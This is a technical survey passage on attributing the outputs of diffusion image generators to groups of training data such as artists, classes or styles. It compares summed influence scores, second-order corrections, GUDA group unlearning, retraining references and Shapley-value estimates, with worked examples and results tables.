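In Lin and colleagues' experiment, an average artist supplied 19 of the 5,000 paintings, so the factor would be 1.004. It would be 1.05 for every CIFAR-20 class. If a generator behaved like an average, this error would be far too small to explain why TRAK ranked contributors so poorly.

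### Copies in linear regression

Linear regression is complicated enough to show both faults at once and simple enough to solve exactly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, use it to compare three quantities: the influence estimate, the exact leave-one-out effect and the exact group effect. The comparison depends on a point's leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the fitted line towards itself. If $v$ is the influence estimate for one point, the exact effect of deleting it is $v/(1-h)$. If the dataset contains $c$ copies of the point, the exact effect of deleting them all is

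$$\frac{c\,v}{1-ch}$$

If four copies each have a leverage of 0.2 and an influence estimate of 1, their summed influence is 4. Their exact leave-one-out effects are 1.25 each, which add up to 5, but deleting all four copies together has an effect of 20. The summed influence is therefore too low by 16, of which 15 comes from adding single-point effects and 1 from error in the influence estimates.

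In the average, every point has a leverage of $1/n$, so only the size of the group mattered. In regression, leverage varies between points, so the sum can rank even groups of equal size in the wrong order. Four copies of another point, each with a leverage of 0.01 and an influence estimate of 2, have a summed influence of 8 and a joint effect of 8.3. The sum ranks them above the first group, although their true effect is less than half as large.

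Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which deleting a second point partly undoes the effect of deleting the first. Deleting either point alone may raise the output, yet deleting both raises it less than deleting one of them.

This matters for removal tests because the images with the largest individual effects need not form the group with the largest joint effect. Hu and colleagues prove that choosing points by their individual effects can miss the most influential group, even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects. An adaptive procedure instead deletes the top point, refits the model and rescores the remaining points before each further deletion. It found more influential groups than a single ranking did at every group size they tried, in a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network for handwritten digits.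 But it requires repeated refitting and has trouble with duplicates. In the example of the two paintings, every first deletion has an effect of 0, so the initial scores give no basis for choosing either copy.

Hu and colleagues also object to the LDS because a method could score well by fitting the assumption of additivity instead of measuring influence accurately. When the LDS uses random subsets of images, almost every subset keeps some images in every common style, so the test rarely shows what happens when a style disappears. A good LDS on such subsets is therefore weak evidence that summed per-image scores are accurate for coherent groups such as styles. Subsets that keep or remove all of a contributor's images together, as in the experiments with artists, are a more relevant test.

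### How well sums work in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough test of how large these errors are on real data, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they built about 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, retrained the model once without each group, and compared the resulting change with the group's summed influence.

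The 1,700 groups were chosen to try to make the summed scores fail. Some groups consisted of examples with similar features or gradients, some came from one class, and some were random. In 1,200 of the groups, the examples all had a strongly positive or strongly negative influence on one test example.

The sums ranked the groups very well, with Spearman correlations between predicted and true effects of 0.89 to 0.99 across the datasets and three output functions (the prediction on a test example, the loss on it, and the loss on the removed group). But the predicted effects were usually too small. Koh and colleagues plot the shortfall for every group and give no single summary number, but they describe the absolute and relative errors as potentially quite large. For comparison, when 25% of the data is removed from an average, the true effect is a third larger than the summed influence.

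The underestimate did not hold in one case, when the output function was the loss on a test example and removing the group lowered that loss. This is probably because the loss curves upwards as the parameters move, which adds to a rise in loss and offsets part of a fall.

The correlations were somewhat lower for one of two naturally occurring sets of groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, the summed influence of each worker's examples had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the true effect of removing them, depending on the genre of the test sentences. For the groups defined by 28 rules that had labelled the sentences about chemicals and diseases, the correlation rounded to 1.

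The design may slightly overstate how well the sums work. The constructed groups vary a hundredfold in size, and many have extreme predicted effects. A high rank correlation is easier to get when the true effects are far apart. Artists who each supply a fraction of a percent of the paintings are probably much harder to rank.

Koh and colleagues also attribute most of the error to the influence function's curvature term, which still includes the removed group's share. The Newton approximation uses only the curvature of the remaining data, and it was close to the true effect on most of the datasets. It needs a new matrix inverse for every group, so it takes much more computation than adding up scores.

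"On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects" does not prove that summed influence should rank groups well. Using artificial data, it constructs groups for which the summed influence has the opposite sign to the Newton approximation, and others for which the two are poorly correlated even though each group contains only copies of one point. It leaves open whether its good results on real data extend to neural networks.

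Later papers on image generators sometimes cite this study for more than it shows. Murata and colleagues cite it as evidence that adding up influences often fails to capture how the members of a group interact. That is fair for the size of the effects, but it omits the main finding that the ranking was nearly right. Lu and colleagues are closer when they write that additive scores often underestimate a group's influence. Lin and colleagues cite the study both for the errors that summing causes and to justify summing TRAK scores, which they call the principled way to combine them. The study supports both statements for influence functions in logistic regression, but it did not test TRAK or any image generator.

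### Second-order corrections

If the first-order estimate is too crude, one can add the next term. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, do this for the parameters. Let $u$ be the shift in the parameters that the summed influence predicts, $p = m/n$ the share of the data in the group, $H$ the curvature of the average loss on the full training set, and $H_S$ the average curvature of the loss on the group's members. Removing the group then shifts the parameters by about

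$$\frac{1}{1-p}\,u + \frac{p}{(1-p)^2}\,\big(H^{-1}H_S - I\big)\,u$$

The factor $1/(1-p)$ is the $n/(n-m)$ from the averaging example. The other term is large when the group supplies more than its share of the curvature in the direction it moves the parameters, so that few other examples constrain them. In the averaging example, every value has the same curvature, so this term is zero and the formula gives exactly 0.33 and 0.50 for the two groups in the table. The formula is less accurate for the four high-leverage copies. In a large dataset, it raises the estimate from 4 to about 7.2, but the true effect is 20.

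Basu and colleagues tested the correction on handwritten digits, using logistic regression. When they removed more than 36% of the data at random, the correction nearly always raised the Pearson correlation with the true effects by more than 40%. For groups from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every size. They plot the correlation separately for each group size, and a factor that depends only on size can't change the correlation among groups of the same size, so the gain must come from the curvature term. But on a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the plain sum nor the corrected version correlated significantly with the true effects.

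Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different part of the estimate. They keep the first-order estimate of the parameters but allow for curvature in the output function $f$. With $q$ the gradient of $f$ and $H_f$ its matrix of second derivatives, they estimate the change in output as

$$q^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top H_f\,u$$

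The second term contains a contribution from every pair of images in the group. If two images shift the parameters by the same amount in the same direction, this term is four times as large for the pair as for one image, while the first term doubles. If the shifts are equal and opposite, the pair's contributions cancel.

Neither correction replaces the other. In the averaging example, the output function is the parameter itself, so $H_f$ is zero, and Heo and colleagues' method leaves the estimates at 0.30 and 0.25, in the wrong order.

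Their experiments still help to answer the question that Koh and colleagues left open. They retrained models for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, and built groups of similar examples. The rank correlation for summed influence was high on handwritten digits but close to zero on the harder combinations. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as summed influence. Adding the pairwise term improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67, while Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results. So the near-perfect rankings in logistic regression do not extend to neural networks in general, at least not for groups of similar examples, such as an artist's paintings.

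Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. When data is added, the sum overestimates the benefit of similar examples because it counts what they have in common repeatedly. From about 270,000 training examples, they selected 5% for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average test score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for choosing at random. Including the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. The experiment tested data selection rather than credit, but it shows that redundancy can make a ranking of single examples worse than random selection even in a large model.

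### Scoring the group in one step

It might seem that one could avoid the problem by computing one score for the whole group. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, put all the images of a group into one batch, compute the gradient of their total loss and insert it into the influence function. Lu and colleagues describe this as computing the group's influence directly. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

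$$q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\sum_{i\in S} L(x_i;\theta)\Big) = \sum_{i\in S} q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

For a fixed curvature matrix, the group score is therefore the sum of the per-image scores, so the two copies of the painting have a group score of 0 if each copy scores 0.

Grouping is faster because it takes one gradient per group instead of one per image. With groups of 1,024 images, TracIn took 7 seconds instead of 311 on a dataset of handwritten digits, and 35 seconds instead of 492 on CIFAR-10. Removing the top-ranked groups of up to 64 images lowered a classifier's accuracy about as much as removing the top-ranked single images. Ley and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the identity holds for any model, including a diffusion model.

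For TRAK the equality no longer holds, because Ley and colleagues also build its curvature matrix from the group gradients. If two images in a group have the gradients 1 and −1, their squares add up to 2, but the group's gradient is 0 and so is its square. The matrix then omits both images, even though each constrained the parameter. Ley and colleagues reduce this error by grouping images with similar gradients. Groups defined by artist or brand can't be chosen this way, so the error may be larger for them.

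### What carries over to image generators

The example of the two paintings applies to any model because it doesn't depend on how the model learns. Redundancy is probably normal for image generators. Diffusion models trained on separate data can generate nearly the same pictures, so almost any single image has substitutes, though a whole style may have few.

The underestimate is less certain to occur in diffusion models. Koh and colleagues found it in convex models trained to their optimum. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random halves of diffusion models' training data, their influence functions predicted changes that were too large. Multiplying the scores by $n/(n-m)$ would have made that error worse.

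Lin and colleagues measured leave-one-out effects for contributors by retraining, which provides some evidence about whether effects add in generators. When they summed these effects to predict models trained on half the contributors, the LDS was −1.2% for the celebrities and 3.7% for the artists, with intervals of ±6 and ±8 points. Because the effects were measured, errors in gradients or curvature cannot explain the low scores. Either the effects don't add, or the effect of one artist in 258 is too small to measure above the noise of retraining. The LDS was 30.7% for CIFAR-20, where each contributor holds a twentieth of the data, which suggests that noise is at least part of the problem. Tests that remove a whole object class or art style don't involve summing effects.

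### Sum, mean or maximum

When contributors supply different numbers of images, the method of combining the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. For example, a correct rule would have to work when three artists supply 100 paintings and the property of interest is the paintings' average rating, which is 5.

| Artist | Paintings | Mean rating | Highest rating | Sum of ratings | Sum of (rating − 5) | Fall in the average without the artist |
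|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.0 | 7 | 14 | 4 | 0.04 |
| B | 20 | 6.0 | 8 | 120 | 20 | 0.25 |
| C | 78 | 4.7 | 9 | 366 | −24 | −1.09 |

Artist B contributes most to the average, and removing artist C would raise it. Ranking the artists by mean rating puts A first, because the mean doesn't account for A having supplied only two paintings. Ranking them by highest rating or by the sum of their ratings puts C first. Only the sum of the deviations from 5 gives the right order. That sum is 100 times the summed influence, which still understates C's effect by a factor of 4.5 because C supplied most of the data.

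Influence function scores add up to zero at the optimum, so each score is already a deviation from the average. A contributor gets a high total only if its images help more than average, which makes summing the natural rule. This justification does not apply to relative influence, renormalised influence or DAS, which rescale or square each image's score. D-TRAK's scores need not add up to zero either, so its totals may partly reflect how many images a contributor supplied.

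Similarity scores have no natural zero that marks an image as contributing nothing. If every painting has a CLIP similarity between 0.5 and 0.8 to the generated images, an artist with 20 paintings will have a higher total than one with 10, whatever the paintings look like. Lin and colleagues avoid this by taking the mean or the maximum, but those rules discard the size of the contribution. Subtracting the training set's average similarity from each score before summing would preserve that size.

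The choice between the mean and the maximum can matter even when contributors supply similar numbers of images. On the faces, the LDS of pixel similarity was negative with the mean and positive with the maximum.

If payment depended on the scores, contributors would adapt to the rule for combining them. Under a mean, an artist could earn more by submitting only their best-scoring painting. Under a sum of positive scores, they could earn more by submitting more images, including near-copies. An artist could also split a collection of similar paintings between two accounts and collect almost twice the credit under a mean or a maximum, while a sum would give the two accounts the same total as one.

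## Removing a whole class or art style: a direct test

To test whether summed scores are accurate for a group, one can delete the group from the training data, retrain the model and measure the difference. Murata and colleagues did this for object classes and art styles. They also built GUDA (Group Unlearning-based Data Attribution), which avoids retraining by making a trained model unlearn a group. They used the retrained models as the reference for evaluating GUDA, CLIP similarity and per-image gradient scores summed by group.

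### Leave-one-group-out retraining

Let $D_k$ be the images of group $k$, and let $B(x;\theta)$ be the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to picture $x$. The contribution of group $k$ to a generated picture is

$$\tau_k(x) = B\big(x;\theta(D)\big) - B\big(x;\theta(D\setminus D_k)\big)$$

A positive value means the model fits the picture better when its training data includes the group. To compute the bound, Murata and colleagues add noise to the picture at many levels and measure how far the model's denoising steps are from the correct ones. They use the same noise for every model, which removes one source of random differences.

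The first term is the same for all groups, so the ranking for a picture depends only on how badly each retrained model fits it. This makes the reference sensitive to chance differences between training runs. If the model trained without frogs were slightly worse at everything by chance, frogs would move up the ranking for every picture. Murata and colleagues trained only one model for each removed class, and testing 2,048 pictures doesn't average out an error that affects all of them. We therefore don't know how closely a perfect method would agree with the reference.

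For the object classes, they trained small CIFAR-10 models from scratch for 2,400 passes over the data. When training the full model, they left out one random class in each pass, so that it got as many training steps as the models trained entirely without one particular class. Retraining took 207 hours on one H100 GPU.

### Making a model forget a class

The obvious shortcut is to continue training the full model on the remaining images only. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrack*, explain why this forgets slowly. The noisy images used in training all come from the remaining classes, so the model gets little practice on noisy images like those of the removed class, and its behaviour there hardly changes. ReTrack trains on exactly those images but gives them new targets:

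1. Take an image from the removed class and add noise to it, giving $x_t$.
2. Find the nearest neighbours $z_n$ of the original image among the remaining images. GUDA uses ten, chosen by pixel distance.
3. Give each neighbour a weight $w_n$ proportional to the probability density of $x_t$ if that neighbour had been the starting image.
4. Train the model to predict the noise that would be in $x_t$ if the clean image were the weighted average of the neighbours:

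$$\bar\epsilon = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\sum_n w_n z_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The weights are the ideal denoiser's, restricted to the neighbours. The full model would turn a noisy picture of a frog back into a frog, but that picture now leads to the most similar pictures of other things.

If the average ran over all the remaining images and the network could fit any function, the best model under this objective would also be the best model for the remaining data. GUDA, however, uses only ten neighbours and 20 passes, applies the new targets only in the noisier half of the process, and omits a weighting factor that exact equivalence requires. This theory may not explain why GUDA works. When Murata and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 50, top-1 agreement with the retrained models stayed between 72.0% and 72.7%, even though there is no averaging with one neighbour.

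GUDA adds a preservation term that keeps the model's predictions on the remaining images close to those of the full model. This term prevents the model from deteriorating, but it probably also suppresses part of the effect being measured. For example, removing trucks from a training set could make a model slightly worse at generating cars. GUDA trains its model without trucks to match the full model's predictions on cars, so it should understate what trucks contributed to a picture of a car.

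### Results for the object classes

The table shows how well each method agrees with retraining, measured on 2,048 generated pictures. Top-3 overlap is the average share of the reference's top three classes that a method also puts in its top three. Guessing would score 10% for top-1 agreement and 30% for top-3 overlap. The running times are for one H100 GPU and exclude training the full model.

| Method | Top-1 agreement | Top-3 overlap | Spearman correlation | Running time |
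|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 47.5% | 0.265 | 2 h 2 min |
| DAS, averaged | 71.6% | 47.3% | 0.267 | 35 h 24 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 46.2% | 0.246 | about 1 min |
| D-TRAK, summed | 60.9% | 46.6% | 0.258 | 30 h 30 min |
| TRAK, summed | 11.8% | 31.3% | 0.030 | 30 h 58 min |
| Retraining | – | – | – | 207 h 47 min |

GUDA and DAS differ by 23 pictures out of 2,048. Sampling error is about one percentage point for each method, so the two are tied. CLIP similarity is clearly behind both and clearly ahead of D-TRAK.

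Murata and colleagues conclude that directly targeting the removal of a group works better than aggregating scores for single images. Their table supports this for D-TRAK and TRAK but barely for DAS. The DAS result doesn't contradict the theory of non-additive effects, because all ten classes have 5,000 images and errors that depend only on group size can't change how the classes rank.

TRAK's near-random result may be largely due to its settings. Murata and colleagues computed its gradients at only ten noise levels, and TRAK also lost most of its accuracy with that setting in Zheng and colleagues' tests on single CIFAR-10 images. Summing may add to the problem if positive and negative scores within a class nearly cancel. The original DAS formula prevents this by squaring each score, but nobody has tested whether this explains the gap.

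All the methods are weak at ranking classes below first place. A method that got the top class right 72.7% of the time and ordered the others at random would have a top-3 overlap of about 43% and a Spearman correlation of about 0.19, not far below GUDA's actual figures. Noise in the reference is at least as likely a cause as the preservation term, since DAS has no such term and did no better. These rankings are therefore of little use for dividing credit among several classes.

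### Aggregation rules, damping and the choice of reference

Murata and colleagues tried four ways of turning DAS scores for images into a score for a class. Averaging all the scores gave a top-1 agreement of 71.6%, averaging the ten highest gave 69.3%, taking the median gave 65.5% and taking the maximum gave 62.5%. The choice of rule changed agreement by up to 9 points, enough to put DAS below CLIP similarity. Because the classes were equally large, the experiment can't show whether summing or averaging is better for artists with different numbers of paintings.

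Damping mattered far more. With a value ten times larger, DAS fell from 71.6% to 29.3%, while a value ten times smaller made almost no difference. GUDA also depends on its settings, though less drastically:

| Change to GUDA | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Half as many passes | 61.0% |
| Weight of the forgetting term divided by ten | 52.0% |
| Highest learning rate tested | 69.9% |
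| A different forgetting method, ESD | 61.9% |

Three of the four changes put GUDA below CLIP similarity. Murata and colleagues could check the settings against retrained models, but a normal user of GUDA would not have those models. CLIP similarity has no comparable settings.

The choice of output function affects the scores about as much as the choice between the better methods. Murata and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a direct estimate of the likelihood in place of the bound. The estimate is noisy, so they averaged five runs and gave every model the same random draws. Top-1 agreement fell to 64.5% for GUDA, 63.9% for DAS, 58.8% for CLIP similarity and 56.6% for D-TRAK. The order is unchanged, which suggests that GUDA's result doesn't depend on sharing a bound with the original reference. But over all ten places, D-TRAK now had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.260, and GUDA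 had 0.187. GUDA matches the bound-based reference on first place 72.7% of the time, while the direct estimate matches it 68.3% of the time.

### Forgetting a style in a text-to-image model

ReTrack's redirection doesn't carry over directly to a model that takes prompts. Deleting a style also deletes the prompts that describe it, so none of the remaining images shows what the model should do with such a prompt. GUDA borrows a target from another style instead. It keeps the object in the prompt $c$ but replaces the words for the style, giving a new prompt $c'$. For a dog in an abstract style, "energetic" and "dynamic forms" might become "grayscale" and "sketchy". The model then learns to treat the old prompt as the full model treats the new one, on the same noisy image:

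$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t,t,c')\big\|^2$$

GUDA draws the replacement style at random, favouring styles whose descriptions are similar according to CLIP. The preservation term stays the same.

This version is less well justified than the one for object classes, because a model that had never trained on the style might not respond to its description by imitating a neighbouring style. It might instead rely on what the base model learned before fine-tuning, or combine several styles whose descriptions share some of the words. Only the comparison with retraining can show whether the substitute is good enough.

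For that comparison, Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas, a dataset of 60 styles with 400 images of the same 20 objects in each style. They removed 16 of the styles one at a time and traced 320 pictures generated from prompts that described the styles without naming them. According to the paper, they fine-tuned the full model on all 60 styles, but the instructions published with their code describe fine-tuning on only the 16. The difference matters because removing one style in 16 is a larger change than removing one in 60. The models are not public, so anyone who wants to check has to retrain them.

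| Method | Top-1 agreement | Top-3 overlap | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 40.5% | 8 h 54 min |
| CLIP similarity | 33.8% | 29.1% | about 1 min |
| Unlearning the query image | 4.7% | 24.9% | 158 h 33 min |
| Retraining | – | – | 46 h 8 min |

With 16 styles, random guessing would give about 6% top-1 agreement and 19% top-3 overlap. GUDA's lead over CLIP similarity is 38 pictures out of 320, too many to be sampling error. Unlike on CIFAR-10, GUDA's rankings are also informative about second and third place. A method that identified the top style 45.6% of the time and ranked the rest at random would have a top-3 overlap of only 29%.

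This experiment didn't include DAS, D-TRAK or TRAK, so we can't tell from it whether GUDA would beat aggregated DAS scores on styles. The only per-image method included was an adaptation of the one in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. It was at a disadvantage because each query took 29 minutes, so Murata and colleagues scored only 20 of the 400 images in each style. Serrà and colleagues also got near-random results from their own implementation of this method. The adaptation's 4.7% is therefore weak evidence against unlearning the query image in general, and no evidence about newer versions such as MUCS.

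The choice of replacement style had little effect on top-1 agreement. Drawing the style uniformly at random gave 44.7%, with agreement on three fewer pictures than when CLIP was used to help choose it, but top-3 overlap fell from 40.5% to 33.2%. Deleting the style words without replacing them lowered top-1 agreement to 40.0%, which was still higher than the agreement for CLIP similarity.

GUDA saves much less time here than on CIFAR-10, because fine-tuning was already short. GUDA needs 2,000 steps per style, while retraining needs 10,000. Retraining for all 16 styles takes two days on one GPU, which might be reasonable for someone settling a serious dispute. At the same speeds, testing 258 artists would take about five days with GUDA or four weeks with retraining.

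### Does the effect belong to the style?

Deleting any large set of images can make a model worse at everything. This doesn't change GUDA's rankings much, since the groups are equally large, but it could give a positive score to a group that contributed nothing specific. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*. They took a training set of ukiyo-e prints and Post-Impressionist paintings, retrained the model either without one style or without an equally large random selection from both, and measured the denoising error on held-out pictures.

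Compared with random deletion, deleting a style raised the error on that style more than on the other. The difference was 0.0013 for ukiyo-e and 0.0015 for Post-Impressionism. The effect is therefore specific to the style, although Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. Part of the difference may also come from the style that was kept, because deleting all the ukiyo-e prints leaves every Post-Impressionist painting in the training set, while random deletion removes some of them.

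Other results by Zhang and colleagues are a reason not to generalise from DAS's good performance on CIFAR-10. They checked whether the top-ranked training images had the same label as the generated image, which tests retrieval, not influence. Among five painting styles, 95% of DAS's top five images had the right style, compared with 63% for D-TRAK. On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, only 12% of DAS's top five came from the right family of classes, compared with 45% for D-TRAK.

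### Overlapping groups and pretrained models

The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are easy to tell apart, and in most pictures a single object fills the frame, so a plain image classifier would have been a natural baseline. In a real dispute, the contributors' work may be much more alike, for example when two illustrators work in the same genre.

GUDA also requires every image to belong to exactly one group. But a Cubist portrait by Picasso could be grouped by artist, style or subject, and a collection may contain misattributed works. Murata and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelling by moving 5% of the images in every class to another class and retraining the references with the faulty groups. GUDA's top-1 agreement fell to 67.3%, DAS's to 66.6% and CLIP similarity's to 60.6%, a loss of 5 to 6 points for each. They didn't test overlapping groups, where removing an artist also removes part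 of a style.

The style references are also limited because they all start from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion model, which may already have learned a lot about a style such as Cubism. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Opt-In Art* that 32.9% of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, a closely related version, contain artwork (more than 191 million images). A small score for a style can therefore mean that the base model had already learned the style.

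However, a model can imitate a style without pretraining on art. Ren and colleagues trained a model on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out nearly all the art, then fine-tuned it on 9 to 50 paintings per artist. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred its imitations to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. A model can learn a style in either pretraining or fine-tuning, but the references measure only what the fine-tuning images add. An artist would need a base model trained without their work to find out how much the whole model depends on it.

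## Estimating group effects directly with Shapley values

GUDA and the retrained models behind it remove one group at a time from the full training set. If two art styles can substitute for each other, removing only one changes little, so both get almost no credit. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, avoids this by averaging a contributor's effect over every combination of the other contributors.

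### The formula and the two copies

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ the output function of a model trained only on the data of the contributors in $S$. The Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the subset $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of the same size as $S$, so every size from 0 to $n-1$ gets the same total weight. Equivalently, if the contributors arrive one at a time, the Shapley value of $i$ is the average change in output when $i$ arrives, taken over all possible orders.

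If a different artist supplied each copy in the earlier example of two copies of the only painting in some style, whichever copy is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each artist's copy comes first in half of the orders, so each artist has a Shapley value of 0.5. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding a copy last, so it gives both artists 0.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) sets out three conditions for dividing credit fairly. A contributor who never changes the output gets nothing, two interchangeable contributors get the same credit, and if the output is the sum of two quantities, each contributor's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. A fourth condition, efficiency, requires the values to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole gain from training on everyone's data. Only the Shapley value meets all four. Shapley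 values can be negative. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the data of 22 British health centres for predicting cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) points out that a ranking doesn't need efficiency, but dividing a sum of money does. Payments also depend on $v(\varnothing)$, the output without any contributor's data. Raising it by 1 lowers every Shapley value by $1/n$, which changes the shares but not the ranking. The base model is a natural starting point for a fine-tuned generator, but a generator trained from scratch has none, because an untrained network produces only noise.

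### Sampling instead of training every combination

Exact Shapley values require a trained model for each of the $2^n$ subsets of contributors, which means only 16 models for four contributors. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. Their output function was the log-likelihood of one picture, and the painter whose style the picture resembled got the largest share. When the picture was unrelated to any of them, the shares were nearly equal. Because the shares always add up to 1, the painters would divide the full royalty for such a picture even if none of them had contributed much to it. Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners.

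Twenty contributors have 1,048,576 subsets. Lin and colleagues needed 98 minutes to train and test one CIFAR-20 model, so computing exact Shapley values by training a model on every subset would take nearly 200 years on one GPU. For the 258 artists, the number of subsets has 78 digits.

Lin and colleagues therefore train on $M$ sampled subsets and find the Shapley values by regression. They look for values $\beta_i$ whose sums come as close as possible to the measured outputs:

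$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i - v(S_j)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

The probability of drawing a subset of size $s$ is proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$. With 20 contributors, subsets of size 1 or 19 are each about five times as common as subsets of size 10. If the regression covered all subsets with these weights, its solution would be exactly the Shapley values, even when the effects don't add. For the two copies of the painting, the regression fits two subsets, each with one artist and an output of 1, under the constraint $\beta_1+\beta_2=1$. The best fit is $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.5$.

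### Sparsified fine-tuning

Sampling reduces a million models to a few hundred, which is still a lot of training. Lin and colleagues make each one cheaper:

1. Prune the trained generator by deleting the weights closest to zero. This reduced the CIFAR-20 model from 35.7 to 19.8 million parameters and the face model from 274 to 70.9 million.
2. Fine-tune the pruned model briefly on the full training set to restore its quality.
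3. For each sampled subset, continue training the pruned model on that subset's images alone, for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-20, 500 on the faces and 200 on the paintings.
4. Generate images, measure the property and fit the regression.

The third step replaces retraining from scratch. The model forgets the removed images only slowly, a weakness that Shi and colleagues identified. Lin and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded, but their proof assumes a convex loss and an unlimited number of steps. In practice, the properties of fine-tuned and retrained models agreed better after more steps, though the correlation for the paintings was still only about 0.45 to 0.7.

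Two faster unlearning methods matched retraining less closely than sparsified fine-tuning did. Lin and colleagues measured the FID between each method's images and those of retrained models, where lower is better. The average FID was 25.5 for sparsified fine-tuning, 101.3 for a method based on influence functions, and 185.9 for gradient ascent on the removed images.

Processing one subset, including image generation, took 18 minutes for CIFAR-20, 23 for the faces and 11 for the paintings, or 5, 10 and 19 times faster than retraining. On eight GPUs, each experiment took less than a day instead of 4.3, 10.4 and 17.1 days. For the paintings, almost all the saving came from fine-tuning instead of retraining, since fine-tuning took about as long without pruning as with it.

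The table gives the LDS, in percent, for predicting models retrained on half the contributors.

| Method | CIFAR-20, 20 classes | Faces, 50 celebrities | Paintings, 258 artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, retrained | 30.66 | −1.22 | 3.74 |
| Shapley, retrained | 70.58 | 28.58 | 52.30 |
| Shapley, fine-tuned without pruning | 39.60 | 13.77 | 61.44 |
| Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | 61.48 | 26.34 | 51.61 |

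For the paintings, the paper's main table lists 61.44% for sparsified fine-tuning. Two appendix tables give that figure for fine-tuning without pruning and 51.61% for the sparsified version, so 51.61% is probably correct. Both figures are far above the 24.85% achieved by average aesthetic score, the best of the simpler methods.

Surprisingly, fine-tuning without pruning beat full retraining on the paintings, even though it is meant to approximate full retraining. Perhaps fine-tuned models differ less by chance because they all start from the same parameters. On the faces, even full retraining reached only 28.58%, so the low score there doesn't come from the approximation.

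### Why leave-one-out declines

The LDS of leave-one-out fell from 30.66% with 20 contributors to 3.74% with 258. The three experiments also differ in their models and properties, so the number of contributors may not be the only cause. But retraining noise would produce such a decline, since it hides the small effects of small contributors, and leave-one-out estimates each effect by comparing just two models. The regression uses every model to estimate each contributor's effect. With 500 subsets, each contributor is present in about 250 and absent from the rest, and averaging over that many models reduces the seed noise in the comparison by a factor of about 16.

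That precision comes partly from using more models. For CIFAR-20, leave-one-out needs only 21, while the Shapley values used 500. However, Shapley values from just 100 retrained models had an LDS of 48.84%. Sparsified fine-tuning needs more subsets to reach that level, with an LDS of −5.41% from 100 subsets, 38.00% from 200 and 63.62% from 400. But fine-tuning about 500 pruned models takes only as long as retraining 100 models, so the sparsified version is still the better choice when compute time is limited.

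The fine-tuning shortcut can also produce very inaccurate estimates. When Lin and colleagues used it without pruning to measure leave-one-out effects on CIFAR-20, the LDS was −66.06%. With pruning, the LDS was 27.43%, close to the result for retraining.

### An additive score on an additive test

The LDS is a favourable test for these values because the regression fits sums of contributor values to the outputs of models trained on random subsets, and the LDS checks such sums on other random subsets. TRAK and similarity scores never use a model trained on a subset. A high LDS therefore shows that the values can predict outputs for new combinations of contributors, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the values are fair or that the amounts are right.

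Lin and colleagues also tried the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's effect over all subsets with equal weight. With retrained models, it reached only 37.11% on CIFAR-20 and 16.19% on the paintings, although in theory it should suit this test, because most subsets contain about half the contributors, as the test subsets do. Noise is a likely reason for the low scores, since models trained on half the data differ less from one another than models trained on very small and very large subsets.

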